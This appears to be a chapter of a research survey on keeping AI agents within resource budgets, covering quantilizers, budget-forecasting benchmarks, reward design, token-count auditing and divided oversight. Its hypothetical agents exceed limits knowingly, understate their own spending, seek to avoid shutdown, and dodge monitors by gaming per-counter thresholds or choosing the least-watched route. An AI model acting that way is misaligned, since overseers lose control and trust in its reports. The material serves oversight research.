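A deadline does not limit what the agent uses before it passes. If the workshop agent can order 50 recounts at once, it may do so at 5 p.m. A short deadline does leave little time to build anything, and *Superintelligence 12* notes that short horizons and goals that take few resources make working directly on the goal more attractive than investing in infrastructure.

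*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a version of this idea called *myopic* training, in which the developer does not update the model on outcomes beyond a fixed time horizon. The model therefore gets no reward for elaborate plans whose results come later. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that this method, combined with approval of individual steps, could prevent language-model agents from learning multi-step reward hacking.

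A target that repeats may also discourage endless checking. Suppose the agent must make exactly 1,000 parts every month. Taking over a neighbour's computers for another recount might improve this month's chance of success by a millionth. If there is one chance in a thousand that the workshop's owner responds by closing it, the agent risks losing every later month for almost no gain. This works as long as people can resist the agent. A repeating target also gives the agent a reason to protect next month's production by stockpiling steel or avoiding being switched off. Su raised the same worry about agents that value staying in service.

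### Agents that accept a good enough result

These replies change the goal but still assume an agent that looks for the best way to achieve it. Another approach is to change how the agent chooses. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often *satisfice*, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. A *satisficer* accepts any action *a* whose expected value *U(a)* reaches a threshold *t*:

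*U(a) ≥ t*.

If the workshop agent needs only a 99.99% chance of having made exactly 1,000 parts, seven checks are enough, because they reduce the chance of error from 1% to 0.008%. The agent may then stop, even though it would lose nothing by checking more.

However, the agent is also allowed to carry on, because the threshold sets a minimum for success and not the maximum for resource use that the owner needs. A plan with a thousand checks meets the threshold just as well as one with seven, and the definition does not require the agent to choose the plan with fewer checks. Its choice depends on how it searches. If the first adequate plan it finds is to hand the job to another agent that maximises, it may do that.

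*Aspiration-Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* goes further and argues for doing without a utility function, the score by which such agents rank outcomes, because no one may be able to write a score that a powerful agent could maximise and still behave well. Forethought, a research organisation, has discussed making AI systems risk-averse, an approach it describes as similar in spirit to the quantilizers below but different in kind. A risk-averse agent would have less reason to gamble on acquiring far more than it needs. It is doubtful that it would also check less, since caution leads an agent to check.

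### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise alternative in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces her abstract, which describes an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Such an agent is dangerous because it searches for the highest-scoring action, which may be one its designers would never have wanted.

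A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, a set of actions that the designers consider reasonably safe, each with its own probability. In the workshop, this could be the production plans that human supervisors draw up, weighted by how often they do so. The agent ranks the plans by expected value, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. If *P(a)* is the base probability of plan *a*, its new probability is

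*Q(a) = P(a) / q*

for plans above the cut-off and zero for plans below it. If several plans tie exactly at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to *P(a)*. With *q* = 1 the agent simply imitates the supervisors. As *q* approaches zero it chooses the best plan that any supervisor might draw up.

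The rule guarantees that no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Suppose one in 10,000 of the supervisor's plans would cause a disaster that the score does not take into account. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% chooses such a plan at most once in 1,000 times, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score. The designers don't have to know which plan is disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer's choice to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

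The guarantee is much less useful for ordinary overruns, because they are not rare. If 3% of the supervisors' plans use more than 2,000 kg of steel, the 10% quantilizer may exceed the limit in up to 30% of months. It may well come close to that, since plans that use more steel often produce more and so get higher scores. The owner could first remove the plans that exceed the limit from the base distribution, but only by measuring how much steel each plan uses, as an outside check would.

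Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. If the agent quantilizes each of 20 successive decisions with *q* = 50%, each decision can double the probability of a bad step, so a particular sequence of 20 steps can become about a million times as likely as under the supervisors. Choosing the whole plan at once avoids this but requires a trustworthy distribution over complete plans. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from.

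The designers also have to choose *q*. A small value improves the plans but weakens the protection, and a large value keeps the agent close to what the supervisors would have done. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects that making an agent optimise less strongly would reduce its performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues that many agents using the decision rules it analyses tend to seek power. Quantilization is one of those rules, so choosing at random from good plans does not obviously avoid the problem.

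### Three failures behind one overrun

Current language-model agents are not built as maximisers or quantilizers. Developers usually tell them the limit in writing, and may train them to respect it. Whether that works depends on why agents exceed their limits now, which is rarely clear from the usage log. If a log shows that a planning task with a $5.00 budget cost $5.80, there are at least three possible explanations.

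- The agent did not know the budget. The owner may have put it in a file that the agent never opened.
- The agent misjudged the need. It knew that $0.90 was left and expected the last step to cost $0.40, but it cost $1.70.
- The agent chose to exceed the budget. It expected the step to cost $1.70 and took it anyway.

The first fault is easy to fix by showing the agent its balance at every turn. The second needs better forecasts or a larger reserve. Only the third suggests that the agent puts the task above the limit, and none of these remedies would help with it.

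To tell whether an agent exceeds its limit knowingly, the owner could display the balance, ask the agent for a forecast before each step, and give it a way to stop and ask for more. An agent that forecasts an overrun and carries on has gone over knowingly. But an agent that wants to exceed its limit has a reason to forecast low, so the owner would need to know how far honest forecasts usually miss.

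### Forecasting what a task still needs

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents worked on box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), questions that require several searches, repairs to real software, and a simulated business with limits on money, time and warehouse space.

The researchers first recorded what each agent used while it did the task. They then replayed the record to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to give a lower and an upper estimate of what the rest of the task would use, or report that it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the model made these estimates afterwards, the resources it used for forecasting did not count towards the task.

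For a task that succeeded, a narrower range scored higher, as long as it contained the number of tokens the agent still needed. If that number was 1,000, a range of 800 to 1,100 scored 0.7, because its width was 30% of the true need. A range of 100 to 900 scored zero because it did not include 1,000.

Most of the models' ranges missed the true figure. In the search task, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time, and its ranges were right 36.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that doing a task well and predicting the resources it will take are largely separate abilities, with a correlation of about 0.35.

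That number is less reliable than it looks. Lin and colleagues describe it as the correlation for three different comparisons: success with correct ranges, success with predictions of whether the task can be finished, and the two kinds of forecast with each other. The business simulation has no success rate, which leaves 15 combinations of model and task for the first comparison. The published results for those 15 give a correlation of about 0.44. With so few combinations, even a reported 0.35 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. The results support the claim that the model best at a task was often not the best at forecasting, but not the claim that capability makes little difference.

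On all four tasks, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

This complicates the cap with an escape clause, which Halac and Yared designed for an agent that knows its own need. If the workshop agent realises only after spending $4.00 that a planning task will not fit within $5.00, its request for more money comes too late to save most of the first budget. The optimism also makes it harder to detect an agent that overspends on purpose, since its low forecasts would look like those of other agents.

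The forecasts were still useful. If the owner had stopped each run as soon as the model predicted that success was impossible, failed runs would have used 28% to 64% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Training improved some forecasts much more than others. After studying examples from Sokoban, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy in predicting whether it could finish. Its predicted ranges for how much it would need contained the true amount 10.5% of the time before training and at most 47% after further reward-based training. A trained model reached 78.5% on the business simulation, so how accurate the ranges can become depends on the task. Models moved to a different task kept only 17% to 36% of their original score.

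*BAGEN* therefore measures the second failure, misjudging the need. It does not show whether an agent that forecasts correctly would keep to the limit, because the agents made their forecasts after the work was done, when they had nothing left to decide.

### One budget for six problems

An agent can also know its budget and stay within it but use it badly. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at a time with one budget for all of them. Each set had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order and without labels. Mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning had 50 sets each. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit, and the software cut the model off when the budget ran out.

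Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times at each level. They used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget for each set of problems. This division beat the model's own in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, and matched it in the other.

The gap varied widely. With tools and the tighter budget, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.9 of six programming problems, when the best division of the budget would have given 2.0. In abstract reasoning it solved 1.8, compared with 4.9 for the best division. The best division had an unfair advantage, because Wang and colleagues calculated it with full knowledge of the test results. With only five runs per level, some of those results were lucky, and picking the best of them will overstate what is possible.

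A simpler comparison avoids most of that problem. Without tools and with the looser budget, dividing the budget equally did better than the model's own allocation for three of the six models according to the abstract, or four according to the main text. Models also did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, even though the order was random, which suggests that they used the budget on problems as they came. A workshop agent that plans six orders in the same way would schedule the first two carefully and have little of its budget left for the last.

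An owner cannot rely on equal shares either. Under the tighter budget, an equal share for GPT-5.5 was 47 tokens per programming problem and 6 per abstract problem, too few to solve almost any of them. Khan got a similar result in tests that split a budget among sub-agents.

Because the software enforced the budget, *R³-Bench* cannot show whether a model would have overspent. It measures something close to the second failure, since dividing a budget well requires judging what each problem needs. It also shows that a hard cap still leaves the agent to decide how to divide the budget. Two agents may both stay within a $5.00 cap, while one finishes six orders and the other finishes two.

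### Limits given only as instructions

The easiest way to give an agent a limit is to write it in the prompt. Researchers first studied this on single answers. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han et al., 2025) found that stating a token budget shortened a model's reasoning, but that a very small budget could lead to a longer answer than a moderate budget, far over the stated limit. Later work studied agents, which must spread one budget over many steps.

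*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test for agents. The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. They carried out requests in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps, by writing short programs. Their budget was set in steps, tokens or calls to the apps. They saw the total and remaining budget at every turn, which all but rules out the first failure. Nothing stopped them from going over budget.

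Before extra training, the larger model kept to its token budget in fewer than half its runs. With a budget of 36 steps, it completed 37% of tasks within the budget, and the smaller model 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but compliance remained weak. Models like these are likely to overrun often if the owner relies on stating the limit in the prompt, even when the agent can see its remaining budget.

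The overruns do not show that the models chose to exceed the limit, because the models may have expected to finish in time, as the optimism found in *BAGEN* would suggest. Lamb and colleagues did not ask the models for forecasts, so their test measures the second and third failures together.

### Training agents to stay within a budget

Lamb and colleagues then trained the models on the same task with rewards that differed in how they treated an agent that went over budget. With a budget of 20 steps, for example, one run might complete the task in 25 steps and another might give up after 18.

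| Reward used in training | Succeeds in 25 steps | Fails in 18 steps | Average gap to the best reward, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty that grows with the excess | 0.875 | 0 | 14.01 |
| Steeper penalty that grows with the excess | 0.76 | 0 | 3.82 |
| No reward for going over | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Fixed penalty for going over | −1 | 0 | 6.00 |

The last column is about success within the budget. At each budget, Lamb and colleagues compared each reward with the best one, then averaged the differences over eight experiments. The reward with the smallest average gap, 2.92 points, combined a penalty on how far the agent went over budget with one that rose when it went over too often.

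The first reward did badly because a success that goes 25% over the budget still earns 0.875, almost as much as one that keeps to it. Withholding the reward from runs that go over removes that incentive, but a run that fails within the budget then scores no better than one that goes over, so an agent that cannot finish has no reason to stop. The fixed penalty gives it a reason, and generally produced the highest compliance. It also led to fewer successes within the budget, perhaps because the agents became reluctant to continue near the limit. The developer still has to choose between violations and unfinished work, but now does so when designing the reward.

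Cutting the agent off during training worked less well than letting it continue and then penalizing it by withholding the reward. The average gap was 7.56 points with the cutoff and 3.33 with the penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that agents learn from what happens after they pass the limit, which a cutoff removes from the run. The cutoff also forces the agent to comply during training, so its record there is no evidence that it would stop by itself.

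With a budget of ten steps, the trained agents made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with about one for the model trained only on success. This was legitimate, because the prompt had advised them to combine calls. But a tighter limit on steps made the agents put more calls into each step, so an owner who limits steps in order to limit calls may reduce calls less than intended.

Compliance also improved for budgets that the agents had not seen in training and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. This is better evidence of a general skill than *BAGEN* found for forecasting, although the agents used the same kind of programming interface on ASTRA. Most comparisons rely on a single training run, and all use two sizes of one model in simulated settings. No reward produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

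Their results do not test the original argument for this approach, which was that building the limit into the agent would cover resources the principal did not think to measure. Because the training reward depends on a count, it penalised only the steps, tokens or calls that the software recorded, and each agent learned to manage one resource at a time. A workshop agent trained this way might learn to respect limits in general, or only to keep the counted number low, and it would behave the same in either case whenever the resource was being counted. To find out which it had learned, a developer would have to train an agent on one resource, state a limit on another that the agent has reason to believe nobody counts, and secretly count it.

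## Whether the usage record can be trusted

A secret count still relies on someone to keep an accurate record. Khan's spending cap assumes that the provider reports its charges truthfully, and an auditor may not notice that a log has been falsified. The risk of a false record is greatest when the record keeper gains from errors. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for the token counts that model providers report and bill for.

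In this research, the party being checked is the provider, a company whose customer is the user. A dishonest provider would report too many tokens, while an agent that wanted to seem within its limit would report too few. Much of the research is still relevant to agents, because in both cases the party being checked writes the only detailed record.

### What a provider gains from a wrong count

Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, describe the arrangement as moral hazard, the economists' name for the trouble that hidden action causes. Suppose a provider charges *r* per token and spends *c* on generating each one. If the model generates *n* tokens and the provider reports *m*, its profit is

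*rm − cn*.

A provider earns the per-token price *r* for each extra token it reports and spends nothing to generate it. If the provider inflated the count by 10%, a user who owed $5.00 would pay $5.50 and would probably not notice.

This is an argument about incentives, supported by experiments with simulated providers. It does not show that any real company overcharges in this way.

### Why the user cannot recount

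The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives an example in which a model outputs "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco". A dishonest provider could claim that the model wrote the last word as "Mor", "oc" and "co". The paper gives the false count as seven, although the split it prints has six tokens. The earlier paper has a clearer example, in which "Damascus" is either two tokens ("Dam", "ascus") or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"), so a user could be charged twice as much for the same word.

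A user with the provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could work out the usual split. But models sometimes generate an unusual split, so a high token count for a single answer doesn't prove that the provider lied.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle, because the user has no text to split into tokens and count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the usage figures for one call to OpenAI's o4-mini. The provider counted 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning the user never saw, so a perfect recount of the visible answer would have covered only 11% of the total. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models.

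Providers have ordinary reasons for hiding the text of a model's reasoning. It is long and full of false starts, competitors could use it to copy the model, and hiding it lets providers change their systems without disturbing customers. Repeating a request would not settle a dispute over the usage record, because the length of the reasoning varies from run to run.

### A test that accumulates evidence

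Velasco and colleagues propose giving a trusted auditor more access than the user has. The auditor sends prompts to the provider and receives each answer along with the provider's report of how it was split into tokens. The auditor also knows the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token. For a private model, the provider would have to grant this access, perhaps because a regulator required it.

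The auditor takes the text of answer *i* as given and estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. To do this, the auditor generates several possible splits and weights them by how likely the model was to produce each one. The evidence from the answer is

*E<sub>i</sub>* = reported tokens − estimated tokens.

The auditor combines the evidence in a running score that starts at *M*<sub>0</sub> = 1:

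*M<sub>i</sub> = M<sub>i−1</sub>(1 + λE<sub>i</sub>)*.

The number *λ* sets how much each answer changes the score. The auditor accuses the provider once the score exceeds 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable chance of accusing an honest provider. If *α* is 5%, the score must exceed 20.

If the provider is honest, *E<sub>i</sub>* averages zero, so the expected value of the next score is the current score. This makes the sequence of scores a *martingale*, the mathematical term for a fair game. The score is like money that the auditor bets on the provider being dishonest, starting with $1. If the auditor had more than a 5% chance of ever passing $20, quitting at that point would be worth more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false accusation therefore stays at or below 5% however many answers the auditor reads. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after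 every answer until it gave an alarm, would accuse an honest provider much more often.

The bound also requires that the score never become negative, so *λ* must be small enough that an answer with an unusually short split doesn't push the score below zero. Velasco and colleagues chose *λ* using 400 honest answers for each model, which gave 0.07 for the Llama model.

Against a dishonest provider, the score tends to grow. With *λ* = 0.07 and two extra tokens per answer, it would rise by 14% with each answer and pass 20 after 23 answers. With one extra token per answer, it would take 45 answers. Real audits take longer because the estimates are noisy, and a rise followed by an equal percentage fall leaves the score lower than it started.

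Velasco and colleagues simulated providers serving small models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. They audited an honest provider 150 times for each model, stopping each audit after 100 answers, and never made a false accusation. Zero in 150 audits is still compatible with a true false-accusation rate of about 2%, which is well within the 5% bound. They also tested dishonest providers that tried to add one, two or three tokens to each answer. The auditor detected them within about 70 answers, and sooner when they added more tokens. Detection times varied more when the provider used only false splits that looked plausible.

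The auditor can also run the test on bills that users saved earlier, and so may still catch a provider that becomes honest when it hears of the audit. The main restriction is that the auditor needs the text. In the o4-mini call, the auditor could check the 326 visible tokens, but not the 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens unless the provider let the auditor read them.

### Estimating the hidden part

Wang and colleagues built PALACE, which uses a small language model to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. They trained the model on examples that included the reasoning, first on general questions and then separately for each subject, rewarding closer estimates more. When a user submits a bill, another program chooses the version trained for the prompt's subject. The auditor flags the bill if the reported count is too far from the estimate.

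The version built on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave these results:

| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error per answer | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

A user who disputed every count that differed from PALACE's estimate by more than a third would wrongly dispute about 36% of an honest provider's mathematics answers. PALACE is more useful for checking totals, because its errors on single answers partly cancel out. But its total for medicine was still off by a sixth, so it could not reliably detect a provider that inflated its medicine counts by 10%.

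A much simpler predictor, which used only the lengths of the prompt and the answer, did better on totals, with errors of between 1.3% and 2.2% in all four subjects. Wang and colleagues think it had memorised the averages of the data, in which case it would mislead a user whose questions were unusually hard. PALACE can be trained only if the provider releases examples of its hidden reasoning. The experiments used reasoning from DeepSeek's models, which is public.

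*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the provider to commit to a token count instead of estimating it. The provider turns each hidden token into a list of numbers, called its fingerprint, and computes a *hash* of each fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. It then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one code is left, which it gives to the auditor. The auditor later asks for a few randomly chosen fingerprints and the codes needed to recompute the final one. If the provider committed to 4,000 tokens and billed for 5,000, it cannot produce fingerprints for the other 1,000 without changing the final code.

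The provider could still have padded the reasoning before committing to it. CoIn therefore uses two small neural networks to check whether sampled tokens fit the passage around them and whether that passage fits the answer. The auditor starts with 30% of the passages and examines more if the result is doubtful.

CoIn detected 94.7% of cases on average when the padding was three times as long as the real reasoning, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged 10% of the tokens. The networks also wrongly rejected about 12% of honest passages in one test and 17% of honest token samples in the other. The full audit combines several such judgments, so neither figure is its false-alarm rate. After a false alarm, the provider has to reveal the original reasoning to clear itself, which gives it a reason to refuse the scheme.

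*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that CoIn, PALACE and the sequential test can all fail when the provider controls the evidence.

### Proofs tied to the computation

Stronger evidence would connect the reported count to the work the computer did. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to request such evidence for a random sample of answers. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model. With each answer, it also commits to the numbers from which the model chose its tokens. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The proof must show that the text and the token count follow from those choices, and how far the committed numbers are from what the promised model would have computed. Small differences are normal, as they are in re-runs of declared work.

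A small random sample is again enough, however many answers the provider serves. If the provider cheats on a fraction *f* of answers and a proof exposes a cheating answer with probability *d*, the number of proofs needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

*ln 0.05 / ln(1 − fd)*.

With *f* = 10% and *d* = 1%, that is about 3,000 proofs. If the provider cheats on only 1% of answers, the auditor needs about 30,000. These figures assume that one flagged answer is enough to conclude that the provider cheated. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues would allow up to three flagged answers a day out of 3,000. One day's audit would then catch a provider that cheats on 10% of answers about a third of the time, and a month of daily audits would almost certainly catch it.

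Ordinary service slowed by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the answer. Guo and colleagues tested whether the method detects cheaper models and less precise arithmetic. They did not test it on inflated token counts, but they argue that extra tokens amount to running a different model, so the same check should expose them. Their prototype ran its proofs inside an *enclave*, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran, so users of that version have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

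Agents complicate the bill further, because one request can set off many calls through several companies. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who authorises two calls to a model. The program running the agent could add a third, and the broker that passes calls to providers could bill for one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. Checking each receipt on its own would not reveal the duplicate.

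In TokenProv, the user first signs a permission that states the allowed models, number of calls and spending. Whenever a call passes from one company to the next, both sign a receipt and keep a copy. The auditor then matches each call that a provider accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. If the broker leaves out a call, the provider's copy can reveal the omission.

In tests, TokenProv's auditor rejected all 1,600 false claims that carried valid signatures. The version with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request. Because a signature proves only who wrote a count, TokenProv also needs an enclave or a mathematical proof of the computation to show that the count is right. The provider can postpone the proof until someone asks for an audit.

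### What the principal still has to trust

A usage record needs less verification if the provider cannot alter the meter that produces it. A principal who rents a server and runs a public model on it can count every token, including the reasoning tokens. If the principal buys API calls from a commercial provider instead, a meter on the connection records the requests and answers but not the hidden reasoning. Power and chip readings are too coarse to show how many tokens that reasoning used.

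A different pricing scheme can also remove the provider's incentive to lie about how it split text into tokens. Velasco and colleagues prove that, among schemes that price each token separately, only those that charge in proportion to the number of characters do this. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it, and the user can count them. This doesn't help with hidden reasoning, where the provider could exaggerate the number of characters.

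| Remedy | What the principal still has to trust |
|---|---|
| An auditor with access to the model | The auditor, who may depend on the provider for payment, and that the provider showed the auditor the model it really uses |
| A meter that the provider cannot write to | Whoever built and installed the meter, and that no use bypasses it |
| Proofs tied to the computation | The enclave or the proof method, and, where the auditor only samples, that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's requests |
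| Payment per character | The provider's word for any text the user cannot see |

If the principal can run the model, the meter is usually the best choice for a small budget. It needs no cooperation from the provider, and the principal can test it by sending a known number of tokens through it. Proofs make more sense for a large customer of a private model, who cannot install a meter in the provider's data centre. An auditor with access to the model is easier to arrange than either, if the visible text makes up most of the bill.

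### When the agent reports its own use

Suppose the workshop agent spends $6.00 on a planning task with a $5.00 limit but reports $4.90, understating its spending by 18%. An estimate based on the finished schedule, using PALACE's approach to estimating reasoning, could easily be wrong by more than that. It would still be useful for ruling out spending of $20, but the owner couldn't use it to tell whether the agent had kept to $5.

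A commitment like CoIn's would stop the agent from rewriting its log later. It would not show that the log was complete to begin with, since the agent could leave out the last call before committing. The sequential test is easier to adapt. With the sign of *E<sub>i</sub>* reversed, the score would grow when reports were too low, and the same bound on false alarms would hold if *λ* were small enough. But the owner would need an unbiased estimate of what each task should have used. The auditor of a language model can calculate one from the model's probabilities, but there is no similar way to estimate what a month of cutting steel should have used.

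Unlike a customer who has only the provider's figure, the owner can compare two reports. Their errors should point in opposite directions, because the agent gains by reporting too little usage and the provider by reporting too much. If the agent reports 80,000 tokens and the provider bills for 100,000, the true figure probably lies between them. The agent therefore probably kept to a limit of 120,000, but the owner would need to investigate further if the limit were 90,000. The comparison is much less useful if one company supplies both the agent and the model, or if the agent copies the provider's figure into its report.

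The signed handoffs in TokenProv suggest a more general rule that the record should come from the other party to each transaction. For the workshop, those records are the steel merchant's invoices and the bank's statements, which the agent cannot change by editing its own log. But as Du and colleagues point out, even a correctly billed job may contain redundant calls.

### A trial that could settle the question

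The experiments above test checks against misreporting methods that the researchers chose. To find out whether a record is good enough for a particular limit, an organisation could run a public model on its own machines with a sealed counter that neither the record's keeper nor the auditor can read. It would hire a separate team to keep the record, tell the team exactly how the audit works, and pay it for every false token that passes the audit. The team would report honestly in some runs so that the organisation could also measure false alarms. Afterwards, the organisation would open the counter and compare its count with the record.

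The trial should measure the largest error that can go undetected. If the team tried 300 times to hide a 10% error and failed every time, the organisation could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed, at least with that team's methods. The record would then be adequate for a budget with 10% to spare, but the trial would not justify relying on it for a budget with only 2% to spare.

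To test an agent's own reports, the trial would use jobs the agent cannot finish within its budget, so that it has to stop, ask for more or overspend. The workshop owner could run such a trial with steel by secretly weighing every delivery and offcut for several months and comparing the totals with the agent's reports. If the reports were wrong and the usual audit missed it, the owner would need to keep weighing the steel.

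## What happens when oversight is divided

The owner can share the checking with others. The bank sees the payments, the steel merchant keeps invoices, customers count the crates they receive, and an outside inspector can visit the stockroom. A limit should be safer when several people watch it than when only one does. But each of them may see only a part while nobody sees the whole, and some may not want the limit kept.

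### Principals who want different things

Economists call it *common agency* when one agent serves several principals who set their terms separately. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied principals who each offer payments to an agent whose action they cannot see. The agent responds to the sum of the offers, so no principal can predict the effect of its own offer without knowing the other offers.

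Suppose the owner takes $2 from the workshop agent for every part above 1,000, while the distributor who sells the parts pays the agent $3 for each one. The owner's penalty alone would be enough to deter overproduction, but with the distributor's bonus the agent gains $1 on each surplus part. Even if the owner counted the parts perfectly and saw the overproduction every month, the counting would not stop it.

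Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals together pay no more than necessary for whatever action the agent takes. But that action is usually not the best one for the principals as a group. It is the best only if the principals, acting together, could have obtained the ideal action at the same cost as if they could watch the agent.

Principals who agree on an agent's limit can still fail to check that the agent keeps to it. If an audit costs $40 and saves two co-owners $30 each, it is worth buying jointly, but neither will buy it alone because that owner would lose $10.

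Some shopping assistants may already serve two principals, the user and the platform. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls an assistant a "double agent" if it seems to work for the user but benefits the platform at the user's expense. A spending cap gives little protection against that. An assistant told to spend at most $30 on a shirt can pick a $29 shirt because the platform earns more on it, and the user's check will show that it kept to the limit. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect such conflicts to matter more once agents act for many people, organisations and other agents that may not know one another's aims.

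### Five counters and one total

Principals who agree can still miss an overrun if they divide the limit among several monitors. Suppose an owner has five workshops, caps each at 200 parts a month, and wants no more than 1,000 in total. A different clerk watches each workshop's parts counter. The counters are not exact, so a clerk raises the alarm only when the reading passes 210. An agent that runs all five workshops and can see the counters can stop each workshop at 210, so no clerk raises the alarm even though the readings add up to 1,050.

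Anyone who adds up the readings can use a much narrower margin. If the counters' errors are independent, some will read high while others read low, and the errors partly cancel. The margin for *n* counters, each with a margin of *m*, is then

*m*√*n* = 10 × √5 ≈ 22,

so a check on the total can raise the alarm at about 1,022, with the same rate of false alarms as a single clerk.

The saving disappears if the counters share a fault. When the errors of any two counters have a correlation of *ρ*, the margin becomes

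*m*√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*).

When the correlation between the counters' errors (*ρ*) is 0.5, the pooled check has a margin of 39 parts. If all five counters always err together, the margin is 50 parts, so the pooled check is no stricter than the five clerks checking separately.

A pooled check is also worse at finding a surplus that comes from one place. Suppose the margin of 10 gives each clerk a 5% chance of a false alarm. At least one of the five would then give a false alarm in 23% of honest months. To bring that down to the pooled check's 5%, the clerks have to raise their alarm thresholds from 210 to just over 214. The chances of an alarm are then as follows.

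| True surplus | Five separate alarms | One alarm on the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 5 parts at each workshop | 29% | 58% |
| 25 parts at one workshop | 97% | 58% |

An agent that knew about only one kind of check could arrange its surplus to evade that check. The owner should therefore run both kinds and accept a few more false alarms.

The conservation rule that Ye and Tan apply to delegated budgets is a pooled check of this kind. It works only if someone is allowed to read every account. One owner with five workshops can do that easily, but five companies might want to keep their production figures secret. They would then have to give the figures to a body they all trusted to reveal only the total.

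### The violator chooses the route

Baker and colleagues make the most developed case for having many monitors. Their scheme for large AI projects has six layers: security functions built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. They describe the layers as largely independent and want each to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the others can make up for any one layer's weak points.

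More layers raise the chance of catching a particular violation. If each of six independent layers has a 50% chance of noticing it, they miss it together only 1.6% of the time. But the violator can choose among several routes, such as hiding a whole data centre or misdescribing the work in a known one, and needs only one to succeed. If layer *i* catches a violation by route *j* with probability *d<sub>ij</sub>*, the chance of catching a violator who picks the best route is

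min<sub>*j*</sub> [1 − ∏<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *d<sub>ij</sub>*)].

The product is the chance that every layer misses the violation, and the minimum reflects the violator's choice of route. Under this *weakest-check rule*, a limit is only as safe as the route where the combined checks are least likely to catch a violation.

Suppose the workshop agent can make surplus parts in three places, and the owner would catch it 95% of the time on the counted press, 80% on a spare press and 30% at a supplier's workshop. The owner's protection is 30%, because the agent can choose the supplier. A better counter on the first press would not raise that figure, but an independent check with a 50% chance of exposing the supplier's work would raise it to 65%.

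The rule assumes that the violator knows roughly how good each check is and can use any route. An agent that chose blindly among the three would face an average detection rate of 68%. The rule also fits deliberate violations better than accidents. Accidental faults, such as a loop that keeps retrying a failed call, are not aimed at the weakest check, so to catch them the owner should strengthen the checks where such faults are most common.

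This reasoning also assumes that every route is equally profitable. With the $90 penalty from the inspection game, a violation that the owner catches 30% of the time is worthwhile only if it gains the agent more than about $39. If the supplier can make only $20 worth of surplus parts a month, the weakest check is already enough to deter that violation. The agent might gain more from a better-guarded route where a much larger violation is possible.

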